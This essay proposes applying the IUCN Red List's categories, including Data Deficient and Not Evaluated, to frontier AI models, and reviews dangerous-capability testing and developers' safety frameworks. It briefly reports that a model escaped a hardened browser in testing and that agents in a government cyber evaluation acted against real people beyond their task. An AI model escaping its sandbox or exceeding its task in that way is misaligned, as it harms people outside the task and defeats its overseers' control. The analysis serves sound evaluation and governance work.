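# A "Data Deficient" Category for AI Models: Applying the Red List's Tiers to Systems Whose Risk Is Unmeasured

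## How the Red List classifies species, and what an AI version would classify

A "data deficient" category for AI models would mark models whose dangerous abilities someone has tried to assess without reaching a usable answer. The name comes from the Red List of Threatened Species, on which the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) sorts animals, plants and fungi by their risk of extinction. The category might help users, buyers and regulators distinguish an AI model with no test results from one that passed its tests. The two can look the same to them because neither has a bad result.

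The International AI Safety Report 2025, as quoted by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, warned that companies were deploying models faster than anyone could evaluate the risks. Compiling results can also hide gaps in the evidence. Epoch AI, a research group that merges many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one index of capability, leaves out any model with fewer than four scores to avoid low-certainty estimates. The rule is sensible for an index, but a reader who looks for a missing model cannot tell whether it is new, obscure or unmeasured. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists as an unsolved problem how to present estimates of AI risk so that people can act on them and still see the uncertainty.

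### The nine categories

In its guidelines for assessors, IUCN (2024) defines nine categories that together cover every species except micro-organisms. A species is Extinct when there is no reasonable doubt that its last individual has died, which assessors may presume only after exhaustive surveys have failed to find any. It is Extinct in the Wild when it survives only in cultivation, in captivity or in naturalised populations well outside its past range. Critically Endangered, Endangered and Vulnerable species face an extremely high, a very high and a high risk of extinction in the wild, respectively, and species in any of these three categories are called "threatened". Near Threatened species do not qualify as threatened now but are close to qualifying or likely to qualify soon.

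That leaves Least Concern, Data Deficient and Not Evaluated, the categories that matter most for a comparison with AI.

| Category | Has anyone applied the criteria? | What the label asserts |
|---|---|---|
| Least Concern | Yes | The species does not qualify as threatened or Near Threatened, and is not close to qualifying |
| Data Deficient | Yes | There is too little information on the species' abundance or distribution to judge its extinction risk, directly or indirectly |
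| Not Evaluated | No | Only that no assessment against the criteria has taken place |

A species is listed as Least Concern after assessors compare the available information with the criteria and find that the species does not qualify for any higher category. IUCN stresses that the label means less concern about extinction than for other species, and does not mean that conservationists can forget about the species.

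Data Deficient and Not Evaluated are not levels of threat, so neither belongs below Least Concern on a scale of risk. A Data Deficient species could be abundant or nearly extinct, and IUCN's definition allows that later research may show it to be threatened. The species may also be well studied in other ways. Biologists might know a frog's anatomy, diet and breeding habits in detail but not how many there are or whether the number is falling. IUCN tells assessors to use Data Deficient only when there is no alternative. Claerhoudt (2026), in *The entanglement between the IUCN Red List and international biodiversity law*, notes that readers commonly mistake the category for something like Least Concern.

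IUCN classifies a species as Not Evaluated when no one has yet assessed it against the criteria, however much or little anyone knows about it. Even careful writers blur the distinction between this label and Data Deficient. Our World in Data's *What does it mean for a species to be at risk* (2023) describes Not Evaluated as the outcome of a first check, in which researchers ask whether they know enough about a species and drop it from the process if they don't. IUCN's definition contains no such check. If it did, many poorly known species would drop out before an assessor could call them Data Deficient, and there would be no record that someone had looked and found too little information.

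### How the criteria came about and how they work

IUCN began listing species by extinction risk in the early 1960s, and by the 1980s the lists had grown into the exhaustively documented Red Data Books. Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues (2026), in *Three decades of classifying threatened species*, recount that the Species Survival Commission, IUCN's network of species experts, wanted a more objective and consistent way to assign categories. In 1987 it appointed Georgina Mace, then of the Zoological Society of London, to lead the work. A first proposal appeared in 1991. Hundreds of the commission's members reviewed and tested it, and IUCN's Council adopted the new system, with its numerical thresholds, in 1994. Doubts about how well the system worked for commercially exploited marine species led to a review. The Council adopted a revised version in 2000, and IUCN published it in 2001.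 The categories and criteria have not changed since, but the guidelines for applying them have been updated 16 times.

The system has five criteria for deciding whether a species is threatened:

- A: the population has fallen sharply, is falling sharply, or is likely to.
- B: the geographic range is small, with further signs of trouble such as fragmentation, decline or extreme fluctuation.
- C: the population is small and declining.
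- D: the population is very small, or its distribution is very restricted.
- E: a quantitative analysis, for instance a simulation of the population, gives a high enough probability of extinction.

A species needs to meet only one of the criteria to qualify as threatened. Under criterion D, according to Our World in Data, a species is Vulnerable with fewer than 1,000 mature individuals, Endangered with fewer than 250 and Critically Endangered with fewer than 50. A species with 200 mature individuals is therefore Endangered even if its numbers are steady and its range is wide. Criterion E uses the probability of extinction: more than 10% within 100 years for Vulnerable, 20% within 20 years for Endangered and 50% within 10 years for Critically Endangered. When the criteria point to different categories, the species goes in the most serious one. Akçakaya and colleagues compare this with emergency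 doctors, who act on a patient's worst symptom instead of averaging it with the healthy signs.

The Red List has five routes to a threatened listing mainly because data on wild species are patchy. Many fishes, invertebrates and plants have no population counts. Assessors use Criterion B most, and it requires only information on distribution and habitat. For forest species, they have inferred declines from deforestation data. The criteria also detect symptoms of endangerment rather than causes, so an assessor can list a species as threatened without knowing what threatens it.

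A species needs to meet only one criterion to be placed in a threatened category, but a finding of Least Concern is only as reliable as the range of criteria the assessor could apply. An AI list would share this weakness. IUCN warns that where the data permit only one or two of criteria A to D, it would be very easy to miss species that belong in a threatened category, and gives this as a reason for setting the thresholds of those criteria cautiously.

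In 2025 the Red List covered 172,620 species, of which 48,646, or 28%, were threatened. An update in December 2026 raised the totals to 180,090 species, 50,633 of them threatened, according to Down To Earth's *44% of freshwater molluscs are threatened with extinction*. Claerhoudt gives the Data Deficient counts for 2025 as 16,141 of 94,436 animals, 6,317 of 76,864 plants and 290 of 1,302 fungi. That is about 13% overall, ranging from 8% for plants to 22% for fungi. The overall share was 14% when Cazalis, Santini and colleagues (2023) wrote *Prioritizing the reassessment of data-deficient species on the IUCN Red List*. They attributed it partly to missing information and partly to assessors who had not handled uncertainty properly, so the same evidence might have supported a risk category for some of these species.

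Not Evaluated is by far the larger group. Biologists have described more than two million species, and over nine in ten have no Red List assessment. Whether a species has been assessed depends more on human interest and convenience than on how much danger it is in. Assessors have covered about 90% of land vertebrates but about 2% of known invertebrates.

It is hard to check whether the categories track real risk by waiting to see which species die out, because a threatened listing can set off the rescue work that keeps a species alive. Researchers have therefore applied the criteria to past cases with known outcomes. In one test that Akçakaya and colleagues describe, assessors received data on pairs of related species, one now extinct and one surviving, from before the extinction. They correctly placed the extinct species in high-threat categories and the survivors in low ones, although individual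 assessors read the same evidence quite differently. Another study found that the criteria would have flagged the passenger pigeon long before it vanished from the wild at the end of the nineteenth century. An AI list would start with much less evidence to test it against, because historical data on some of the risks is limited, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*.

### What an AI version would classify

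The entries on an AI list would be frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry, whereas a narrow system does the one job its makers trained it for. This breadth is one reason the models are hard to assess, because some of the knowledge a model needs to teach chemistry could also help someone poison people.

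A dangerous capability is an ability that could contribute to severe harm. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that Anthropic, a leading developer, had defined thresholds for three areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; autonomous AI research and development; and cyber operations. A dangerous-capability evaluation, run by the developer or an outside group, measures how much of such an ability a model has. The testers might ask the model to solve laboratory problems that normally require a trained virologist, or to break into a simulated computer network.

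How well a model does on a test depends a good deal on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools and further training that testers use to bring out its full ability. A model that fails a hacking task in a plain chat window may succeed once it can run code, read the error messages and try again. Success shows that the model has the ability, but failure could mean either that it lacks the ability or that the testers did not draw it out. For this reason, *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) lists among the fundamental limits of evaluations that they cannot set upper bounds on capabilities. Biologists face a similar difficulty in establishing extinction. Not finding an animal is weak evidence that it is gone, so IUCN calls for exhaustive surveys, at the right times of day and year, before anyone presumes a species extinct.

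Thorough testing also takes substantial resources. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that evaluations differ widely in the resources they require and the strength of the evidence they provide. In one common type of assessment, evaluators compare a new model with models already evaluated to infer its relative risk. This provides weaker evidence than a full set of tests on the new model itself.

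Several developers have set out what they will do with the results in written policies called safety frameworks. Each framework names the capabilities the company watches for and the levels at which it promises stronger safeguards. In early 2025, Anthropic's policy tied capability thresholds to a series of increasingly strict safety standards, and OpenAI's used levels that included "high" and "critical". Anthropic's process began with a check on whether a new model was "notably more capable" than the last one tested comprehensively.

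OpenAI's later framework partly accounts for poorly understood risks by separating Tracked Categories, for which the company maintains a threat model, from Research Categories, which need more threat modeling before they can be tracked. A threat model is an account of how a capability could lead to harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives the company some credit for the distinction but criticizes it for not publishing the threat models in detail. However, a Research Category describes a kind of risk that the company does not yet understand well enough to track, so a buyer cannot use it to learn whether a particular model's tests were conclusive.

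An illustrative AI list could use five labels:

- **Not evaluated**: nobody has tried to assess the model against the criteria.
- **Data deficient**: someone assessed the model against all the criteria, and the evidence could not place it in any tier.
- **Assessed low**, **assessed intermediate** and **assessed high**: the evidence does allow a placement, and the tier reflects how far the model has dangerous capabilities.

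The Red List has more than three tiers, but its two extinct categories have no obvious counterpart in AI, and it seems doubtful that present evaluations could support finer grades. The word "assessed" is there to stop anyone from mistaking a lack of results for a low result. A model that a small company released last week without any safety testing is not evaluated. A famous model with excellent scores in mathematics and programming could still be data deficient, like the well-studied frog, if its biology and hacking tests were inconclusive. If the list copied the Red List's rule that the most serious finding decides, one clear result at the top level would make a model assessed high, while assessed low would require adequate evidence on every capability the list covers.

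No one appears to have published a proposal to sort AI models by the Red List's categories, and no organization maintains such a list. Existing work connecting the two subjects has instead applied AI to conservation. *Evaluating Large Language Models for IUCN Red List Species Information* (2025) tested how well language models know the facts that species assessors use. The models named at least one correct threat to a species in 90.3% of cases but identified the exact set of threats in only 0.2%.

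The closest AI equivalent is probably the traffic-light scheme in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025). Models in the green zone can be deployed routinely with continuous monitoring, and those in the yellow zone need controlled deployment with stronger safeguards. In the red zone, development or deployment should stop until the developer has reduced the risk. All the models the paper assessed were green or yellow. The zones resemble the three assessed tiers quite closely, but each zone is a judgment about a model's risk, so the scheme has no zone for models that haven't been tested.

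The analogy is weakest in what the tiers would measure. The Red List's grades of risk all refer to the same event, the extinction of a species. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) points out that for frontier models, both the effects and their likelihood are uncertain. A list could avoid part of this problem by grading a model's capabilities, such as how much it could help someone build a biological weapon, without estimating how many people want to build one. Capabilities are easier to test, but a reader could not derive a probability of harm from such a tier, whereas criterion E gives a probability of extinction.

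## Choosing what counts as one entry and where the thresholds lie

### What counts as one model

A list that grades models by their capabilities needs a rule for what counts as one model. A company might train one set of weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), offer it in several modes, update it without changing its name, connect it to a web browser and sell it inside a dozen products. If the weights are public, other people can train the model further. Each variant could score differently on a dangerous-capability evaluation.

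Settings alone can greatly change a model's score. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* reports scores for several models with step-by-step reasoning on and off. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, scored 60% on a 2024 mathematics competition with reasoning and 30% without it. But Alibaba's Qwen-3-32b did better on a set of tasks for AI agents with reasoning off (33.9%) than on (26.1%).

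IUCN has had to settle similar questions for the Red List. Its criteria can apply to a species or to a smaller unit, such as a subspecies or subpopulation, but the full species must be assessed first. A subpopulation must also be a biological unit, so the animals on one side of a national border do not qualify. IUCN strongly discourages assessments of very small areas, because animals moving in and out make the results unreliable.

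On an AI list, the main entry could be a dated version of a model's weights, such as the GPT-4o of 20 November 2024. Assessors would test it with the best tools and settings they could find. Modes and products that run on the same weights would share the entry, since an attacker would presumably pick whichever worked best.

For risks that depend on where a model operates, an entry would have to specify the setting as well as the weights. For example, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for AI systems that could carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences. Whether a system crosses it depends partly on how heavily people rely on the system and what sensitive assets it can reach.

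Companies already need rules for when a new version requires new tests. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) generally requires a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. A later version needs another if its added capabilities undermine the company's reasons for accepting the risk. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together, with a justification for each grouping. Grouping saves work, but it can hide an outlier. IUCN gives the example of a Vulnerable species of 600 individuals that taxonomists split in two. One new species has a stable population of 540, while the other has fallen from 60 to 40 and is Critically Endangered.

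Open-weight releases make the problem much bigger, because anyone can produce a derivative. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 came in several sizes, and a reasoning model called QwQ-32b builds on it. In the tests in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, the standard Qwen2.5 of the same size scored 23.3% on the mathematics competition and QwQ-32b scored 70%. A tier for the standard version would tell a reader little about the derivative. The list might handle the family like this:

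| Version | Treatment on the list |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 32-billion-parameter release | Its own entry |
| Qwen2.5, 7- and 72-billion-parameter releases | An entry each, because the weights and abilities differ |
| A compressed copy of the 32-billion-parameter release | No separate entry |
| A version that a shop has fine-tuned to answer customers' questions | No separate entry, unless someone finds a new dangerous capability |
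| QwQ-32b | Its own entry, with a link to Qwen2.5 |
| A phone app that runs QwQ-32b | No separate entry |

It is harder to say when a derivative should raise the tier of the model it came from. If a small team can cheaply add a dangerous ability, the original in effect already has it, since elicitation includes further training. If that training costs as much as building a new model, only the derivative should move. The list would therefore need a standard budget for elicitation. Anthropic's first policy set one at 1% of compute. In October 2024 the company replaced it with a general requirement to match the effort it expects from adversaries. The new rule probably reflects the real risk better, but two assessors could easily interpret it differently.

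Unreleased models roughly correspond to species that biologists have found but not yet formally described. IUCN discourages listing these species. When it does list one, it asks for specimen reference numbers so that others can trace the species, and it removes the entry if no description appears within four years. A checksum of the weight files could identify an unreleased model in the same way. IUCN generally leaves out undescribed species that would be Least Concern or Data Deficient, because listing them does little for conservation. An AI list shouldn't copy that rule. Regulators might particularly want to know about an unreleased model with inconclusive tests, since its developer can still decide not to release it.

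### Capability or remaining risk

The tiers could measure what a model can do or the risk that remains after its developer adds safeguards. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would probably get a different tier under each measure.

OpenAI calls its highest level of cyber capability Critical. According to the company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for Astra.

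By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In expert-led tests, the model had broken out of a hardened browser's protections and run commands on the underlying computer. It had also gained full control of a hardened operating system by combining several of the system's flaws.

OpenAI nevertheless judged its safeguards sufficient for release. They included monitoring, restricted access to the most advanced cyber abilities, and training to refuse harmful requests. In tests that tried to trick the model into helping with disallowed cyber work, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The OpenAI (2026) system card describes Astra as the most capable model the company had broadly deployed. On the illustrative list, Astra would be in the high tier for cyber if the tiers measured capability. If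 they measured the risk remaining after safeguards, an assessor who accepted OpenAI's judgment might place it in the intermediate tier, or even the low one.

The Red List measures the risk that remains with existing protection in place. IUCN tells assessors to apply the criteria whatever conservation measures are in effect, so successful protection can move a species to a less serious category. The Mauritius kestrel went from Critically Endangered to Endangered in 1994, after its numbers rose from eight pairs to between 56 and 68. IUCN attributes the recovery to a ban on hunting. Assessors can list a species as Near Threatened if it would probably become threatened once protection stopped.

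AI safeguards are less dependable than a hunting ban. Safeguards that run outside the model do not apply to a stolen copy of the weights, and users of an open-weight model can train away its refusals. Safeguards also vary between customers. OpenAI's published results on Astra's ability to exploit software flaws reflect a special access programme called Daybreak Blue, not the default product, so a list that rates the risk remaining after safeguards would need at least two tiers for the same weights.

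Remaining risk can also change while the model stays the same. When Google DeepMind decides whether a release is acceptable, it may consider what other public models can do. If they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, the company reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. That may be a sensible way to decide on a release, but on a public list, a model's tier could fall because a competitor had released a similarly capable model with few safeguards.

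Capability therefore seems the better basis for the tiers. But a carefully guarded model would then share a tier with an equally capable one that anyone can download. A separate field describing the safeguards would reduce this problem. Some of the material for this field already exists, since Anthropic has committed to publishing reports every three to six months that analyse the risk left after safeguards for each kind of threat.

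### One tier or one for each domain

A model may be much more dangerous in one domain than in another, so the list could give it separate tiers for biology, cyber, AI research and loss of control (the risk that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it). A single overall tier would be easier to read, but it would need a rule for combining the four.

One option is the Red List's rule that the most serious finding determines the category. IUCN defends this rule as the more precautionary choice when people must make urgent decisions on limited information. The rule also bases the category on the factors most critical to the species' survival. An average would hide those factors by letting less serious findings offset them.

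Suppose a model is rated high for cyber and low for the other three domains. If low counts as 1 and high as 3, the average is 1.5, halfway between low and intermediate. Just by adding four more domains in which the model is also rated low, an assessor could bring the average down to 1.25, although the model would be just as good at hacking.

The Red List's single category comes with a code that preserves some of the detail. "Endangered A2cd" means that the species qualified under criterion A because of a past decline, and the last two letters give the grounds for that finding. IUCN also encourages assessors to record the criteria under which a species meets less serious categories, because recovery planners need that information.

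The worst-criterion rule fits AI less well than it fits species, because the Red List's five criteria are all signs of the same danger, extinction. Biological weapons and hacking are different dangers with different remedies. A bank worried about cyberattacks would learn little from a rating of "assessed high" if the rating was based on biological weapons risk.

A single tier could also hide missing evidence. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* found that no model crossed the yellow line for cyber, but it could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone for biology and chemistry. These results by domain were more informative than the overall finding of green or yellow. It would make sense for the AI list to publish a tier for each domain and use the worst one as the headline. An entry could then read "assessed high (cyber); biology data deficient".

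### Where existing schemes draw their lines

Twelve developers have published safety frameworks, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists capability thresholds among their shared components. The table compares three of these frameworks with the Chinese traffic-light scheme from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI and with the European Union's AI Act. The OpenAI entry refers to the company's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which still supplied the thresholds for Astra in September 2026.

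| Scheme | What it measures | Where the lines lie | Label for a model with missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Capability, plus reliance and access for sabotage | Four thresholds: two for chemical and biological weapons, one for sabotage, one for automated research | None |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Capability in biology and chemistry, cyber, and AI self-improvement | High and Critical | None |
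| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | Capability first, then remaining risk | Critical levels in every domain, with lower "tracked" levels in some | None |
| Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, 2025 | Capability, deployment environment and source of threat | A yellow and a red line | None |
| EU AI Act | The use of a system, or the capabilities of a general-purpose model | Four levels for uses, two for general-purpose models | None |

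A model crosses Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use weapons with serious potential for catastrophe. The higher threshold concerns new weapons with effects at least comparable to those of COVID-19, and a model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use it in place of one of the world's few leading specialists. Models reach the threshold for automated research when they could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or when AI has probably helped double the pace of AI progress.

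None of Anthropic's four thresholds is specifically about cyber, so OpenAI's Critical level for cyber has no direct equivalent at Anthropic. Anthropic's "AI Safety Levels", such as ASL-3, are easy to mistake for tiers of models. They originally referred to both models and safeguards, but since October 2024 they have referred only to safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first policy committed the company to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before reaching the next level. The current policy mostly describes the argument for safety that a developer should be able to make.

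OpenAI dropped its "low" and "medium" levels in April 2025, as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported. The two remaining levels correspond to specific commitments, so the change made the framework simpler to use. It also removed the grade that showed someone had looked for a danger and found little. A model below High now has no grade, whether thorough tests found nothing or the tests were too weak to be conclusive.

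The 2025 framework also did not yet specify how OpenAI would respond to a model at Critical, the highest tier, as *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out. In August 2026, with Astra already in development, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced stronger safeguards and a plan to revise the framework.

Google DeepMind sets each critical level at the minimum capability a model would need to cause severe harm by one of the main foreseeable routes. In 2026 it added tracked levels for significant risks that could appear earlier, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as well as AI research and misalignment. It also sets "alert thresholds" to flag models that might reach a critical level before their next full assessment. These resemble the Red List's Near Threatened category. The company treats a model that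 reaches no tracked or critical level as acceptable for further development and deployment. That is reasonable if the tests would have revealed the capability, but the framework has no separate outcome for inconclusive tests. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the tracked levels but criticises the framework's continued reliance on the company's own judgment.

In the Chinese scheme, red lines mark unacceptable outcomes and yellow lines mark concrete threat scenarios that could lead to them. The finding on biology and chemistry is the closest any of the five schemes comes to a data deficient label, but it appears as a remark in the text, not as a zone. The evaluators also tested whether groups of AI agents would collude in fraud. They assigned no zone because they judged that a model's capability alone could not determine the risk.

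The EU AI Act sorts most AI systems by what people use them for. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring, and sets strict requirements for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. For some other systems, including chatbots, it requires that people be told they are dealing with AI. It places no requirements on most other uses. General-purpose models are sorted separately into two levels, with stricter requirements for those that pose "systemic risk". A model belongs in the upper level if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model trained with more than a set amount of compute.

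The lower level is the default, so a model could be there because it is weak or because nobody has shown that it is strong. The upper level also relies partly on companies' own thresholds. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* explains that providers can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice that requires them to submit a safety framework.

That review, published by the research organisation SaferAI in December 2025, gives little reason to think an AI list could adopt the companies' thresholds as they are. It scored the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored only 54%.

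The weakest area was risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting thresholds. A company that combined the best practices in this area would have scored 39%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because it used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without tying them to a measurable condition. Most scored close to zero on looking for risks not yet identified.

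These scores call for some caution because SaferAI assessed what the companies had written, not what they did, and took its standard from an earlier proposal that shares an author with the review. The scores also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite and Google DeepMind's April 2026 update. Even so, Anthropic acknowledges in its current policy that it cannot yet give highly specific details in advance about which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

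### Whether thresholds can rest on practical choices

Critics have called the Red List's thresholds arbitrary. IUCN replies that extinction risk is continuous, so dividing it into categories always involves judgment, and only practical considerations can determine where the thresholds lie. One such consideration is whether the list is useful, and IUCN points out that the share of species in each threatened category is neither negligible nor overwhelming.

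The thresholds also depend on what assessors can measure. Under criterion A, the highest threshold is a 90% fall in population, because a species might die out before anyone could classify it if the threshold were much closer to 100%. IUCN raised the lowest threshold from 20% to 30% to distinguish real declines from ordinary fluctuations.

The argument about measurement works well for AI. The top tier should start at a level that testers can detect before a disaster confirms it, and the gaps between tiers should be larger than the differences caused by the test setup. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's mathematics score doubled when testers turned reasoning on, so a threshold would mean little without a standard testing procedure. IUCN similarly requires an assessor who measures a decline over the wrong period to rescale it before comparing it with the thresholds.

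Useful thresholds are harder to set when the entries change so quickly. Thresholds could be chosen to spread today's models across the three tiers, but new models would soon crowd into the highest one. Raising the thresholds could then move an old model from high to low even though it could still help someone build a weapon just as well. IUCN avoids frequent changes to its criteria because comparisons over time require a stable system. Anthropic, by contrast, changed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in May 2026. It changed its threshold for automated research in April and again in July, and acknowledged that this one was difficult to define in practice.

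The bigger difficulty is that IUCN, in defending where it cuts the scale, assumes that the scale itself tracks extinction risk. This is a fair assumption for species, because biologists understand why small and shrinking populations die out and have tested the criteria on past extinctions. There is no comparable record of catastrophes caused with the help of AI, so nobody can check whether models just above a threshold do more harm than models just below it, or how much more.

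IUCN's defence can therefore justify a line between two levels of ability, such as between models that can guide a science graduate through making a known weapon and models that can't, but it can't justify treating "assessed high" as a probability of harm. It would be better to define the AI list's tiers by tasks of this kind than by words such as "severe", because assessors could then check a model's test results against the definition.

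## Telling untested models from models whose tests settle nothing

If nobody has tested a model, an assessor cannot compare it with a threshold, and in Red List terms the model is Not Evaluated rather than Data Deficient. A species can be listed as Data Deficient only after an assessment. IUCN requires the assessor to consider all five criteria and document the available data, the sources of uncertainty and why each criterion was inconclusive. If the assessor skips even one criterion, the species stays Not Evaluated.

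A species can be Data Deficient even after people have searched for it. According to Undark's *Conservation Purgatory* (2016), the red-crested tree rat of Colombia had not been seen since 1898, despite organised searches. It was still listed as Data Deficient in 2008, and the available evidence did not allow a judgement either way. In 2011 one turned up at the front door of an ecolodge, and the species is now Critically Endangered.

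IUCN's rule requires assessors to try the criteria on whatever data exist, but it does not require anyone to collect more. This gap would matter more for AI. One of IUCN's hypothetical examples is a hummingbird known from a single skin bought in Bogotá in the 1900s. An assessor could go through the five criteria, explain that there are no data for any of them, and correctly list the bird as Data Deficient. This is reasonable for a bird that nobody can find. But a developer can test its own model at any time, so an assessor who wrote "no data" for every domain would only be recording that nobody had run the tests. The AI list should count a domain as tried only when someone has run a suitable test on the model and reported the result.

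### Why one label would reward doing no tests

If the list labelled both kinds of model "unknown", a company that expected bad results would do best not to test, unless the rules for unknown models were at least as strict as those for models in the high tier. For example, one company might spend three months testing whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon and get ambiguous results, while another tests nothing. Both models would be "unknown", but only the first company would have paid for tests and risked having its model placed in the high tier, which could bring restrictions or worry customers.

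An AI list would have to guard against companies that avoid testing their models, a problem IUCN never faced because a species cannot decline to be counted. Separate labels for untested models and models with inconclusive tests are only part of the answer. If "data deficient" were the more respectable label, a company could ask its model a few biology questions in a chat window, call the answers inconclusive and claim that label. The documentation requirement is the main protection, since it would show how little testing the company had done.

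The two labels also call for different work. If a model is not evaluated, someone needs to run the existing tests on it. A data deficient model has already been through those tests, and repeating them would probably waste money until someone fixes whatever made the results inconclusive.

A test can be missing through no fault of the developer. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people, well beyond their task. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests and could resume most testing only around 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A model released in between could have missed those tests because of the pause. If nobody else ran comparable ones, its cyber entry should still be "not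 evaluated", with the reason noted.

### How an assessor would work through a model

The assessor would start by collecting everything that bears on the model, including material produced for other purposes. METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, did this when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. The public evidence included Anthropic's report, the system card (the developer's published account of a model and its tests) and outside research. METR also used its own estimate of the model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they take people. METR had not made that estimate for the review, but it informed METR's view of what the model could do. Anthropic also supplied non-public material.

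Next, the assessor would grade each piece of evidence. IUCN has a quality ladder for this purpose, which adapts quite well to AI.

| Grade | What it means on the Red List | Example for a species | Example for an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | Well-documented direct observation | A count of all known adults | Expert testers watch GPT-6 Astra break out of a hardened browser |
| Estimated | A calculation from observations, with stated assumptions | The number of adults, calculated from counts of singing males | The success rate on a sample of hacking tasks, as a measure of that whole class of tasks |
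| Inferred | Indirect evidence in the same kind of units, with more assumptions | Population density taken from a closely related species | A sister model's score on the same biology test |
| Suspected | Evidence in different units, or circumstantial evidence | A population decline judged from worsening habitat | Training compute, a general benchmark index or the opinions of staff |

IUCN has a fifth term, "projected", which ranks equal to "estimated" and covers extrapolation into the future or to other places.

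Developers already rely on the lower grades of evidence. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on sabotage found a very low risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 and argued that the finding also applied to future models within a stated scope. The evidence for those future models would count as inferred. *When the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic's judgement about the autonomy of Claude Opus 4.6 rested primarily on an internal survey of 16 people. IUCN would put this survey in its lowest grade, which includes structured surveys of experts who know the species.

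The ladder needs one adjustment for AI. A finding that a model cannot do something is an estimate at best, however carefully the testers recorded the failures, because weak elicitation may explain them.

Some Red List criteria also set a minimum grade of evidence. A suspected decline is enough for criterion A, but one part of criterion C requires at least an estimated decline, and a weaker figure does not count even if it passes the threshold. An AI list should be strictest about evidence for the low tier, where suspected evidence should never be enough. Inferred evidence might be enough when thorough tests have already placed a more capable model from the same family in that tier, since a 7-billion-parameter model is unlikely to manage what the 72-billion-parameter version cannot. A low-tier rating for the smaller model would give no support for placing the larger one there.

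With the evidence graded, the assessor would try each domain in turn. Since the worst domain sets the headline, gaps affect it only when no domain has a clear finding of intermediate or high:

| Cyber | Biology | AI research | Loss of control | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Inconclusive | Low | Not tested | Assessed high |
| Low | Low | Low | Low | Assessed low |
| Low | Inconclusive | Low | Low | Data deficient |
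| Low | Inconclusive | Low | Not tested | Not evaluated |

The last row follows IUCN's rule, though it may seem harsh on a developer that has tested three domains out of four. The developer can change the headline by having someone run the missing test. "Inconclusive" means the evidence is compatible with every tier from low to high. If it is compatible only with neighbouring tiers, the assessor should choose between them.

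Finally, the assessor would record why the tests in each inconclusive domain settled nothing. The record should include the tests, the version of the weights, the tools, the access and the time the testers had, and the result that would have settled the question. Other people can then dispute the reasoning without proving a different answer. For example, Anthropic argued in February 2026 that the catastrophic risk from Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this. METR could make this criticism of the evidence without showing that the risk was high.

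### Why tests come back inconclusive

A test can settle nothing because the testers had too little access. Outside testers can often only prompt a model and read its answers, not inspect its internal workings or train it further. They also tend to have little time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that AISI and Apollo Research, an independent evaluator, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

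An assessor can recognise inconclusive tests by refusals in the results, or by samples too small to separate a real difference from chance. If a safeguard blocks a question about pathogens, the testers don't learn whether the model could have answered it. They need more time and a version of the model that does not refuse, preferably with permission to read its reasoning and fine-tune it.

Charnock and colleagues sort access into three levels. They suggest that the most basic level might suit a minor update, while the fullest might suit a large jump in capability or a release decision that depends on the results. Deeper access could leak trade secrets and take up staff time, but they argue that safeguards from other industries can probably manage both problems. This seems plausible, although they concede that some of the privacy tools they have in mind are not yet efficient enough for large-scale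 use. Better access would uncover hidden dangers and also let testers find their own false alarms by rerunning their tests.

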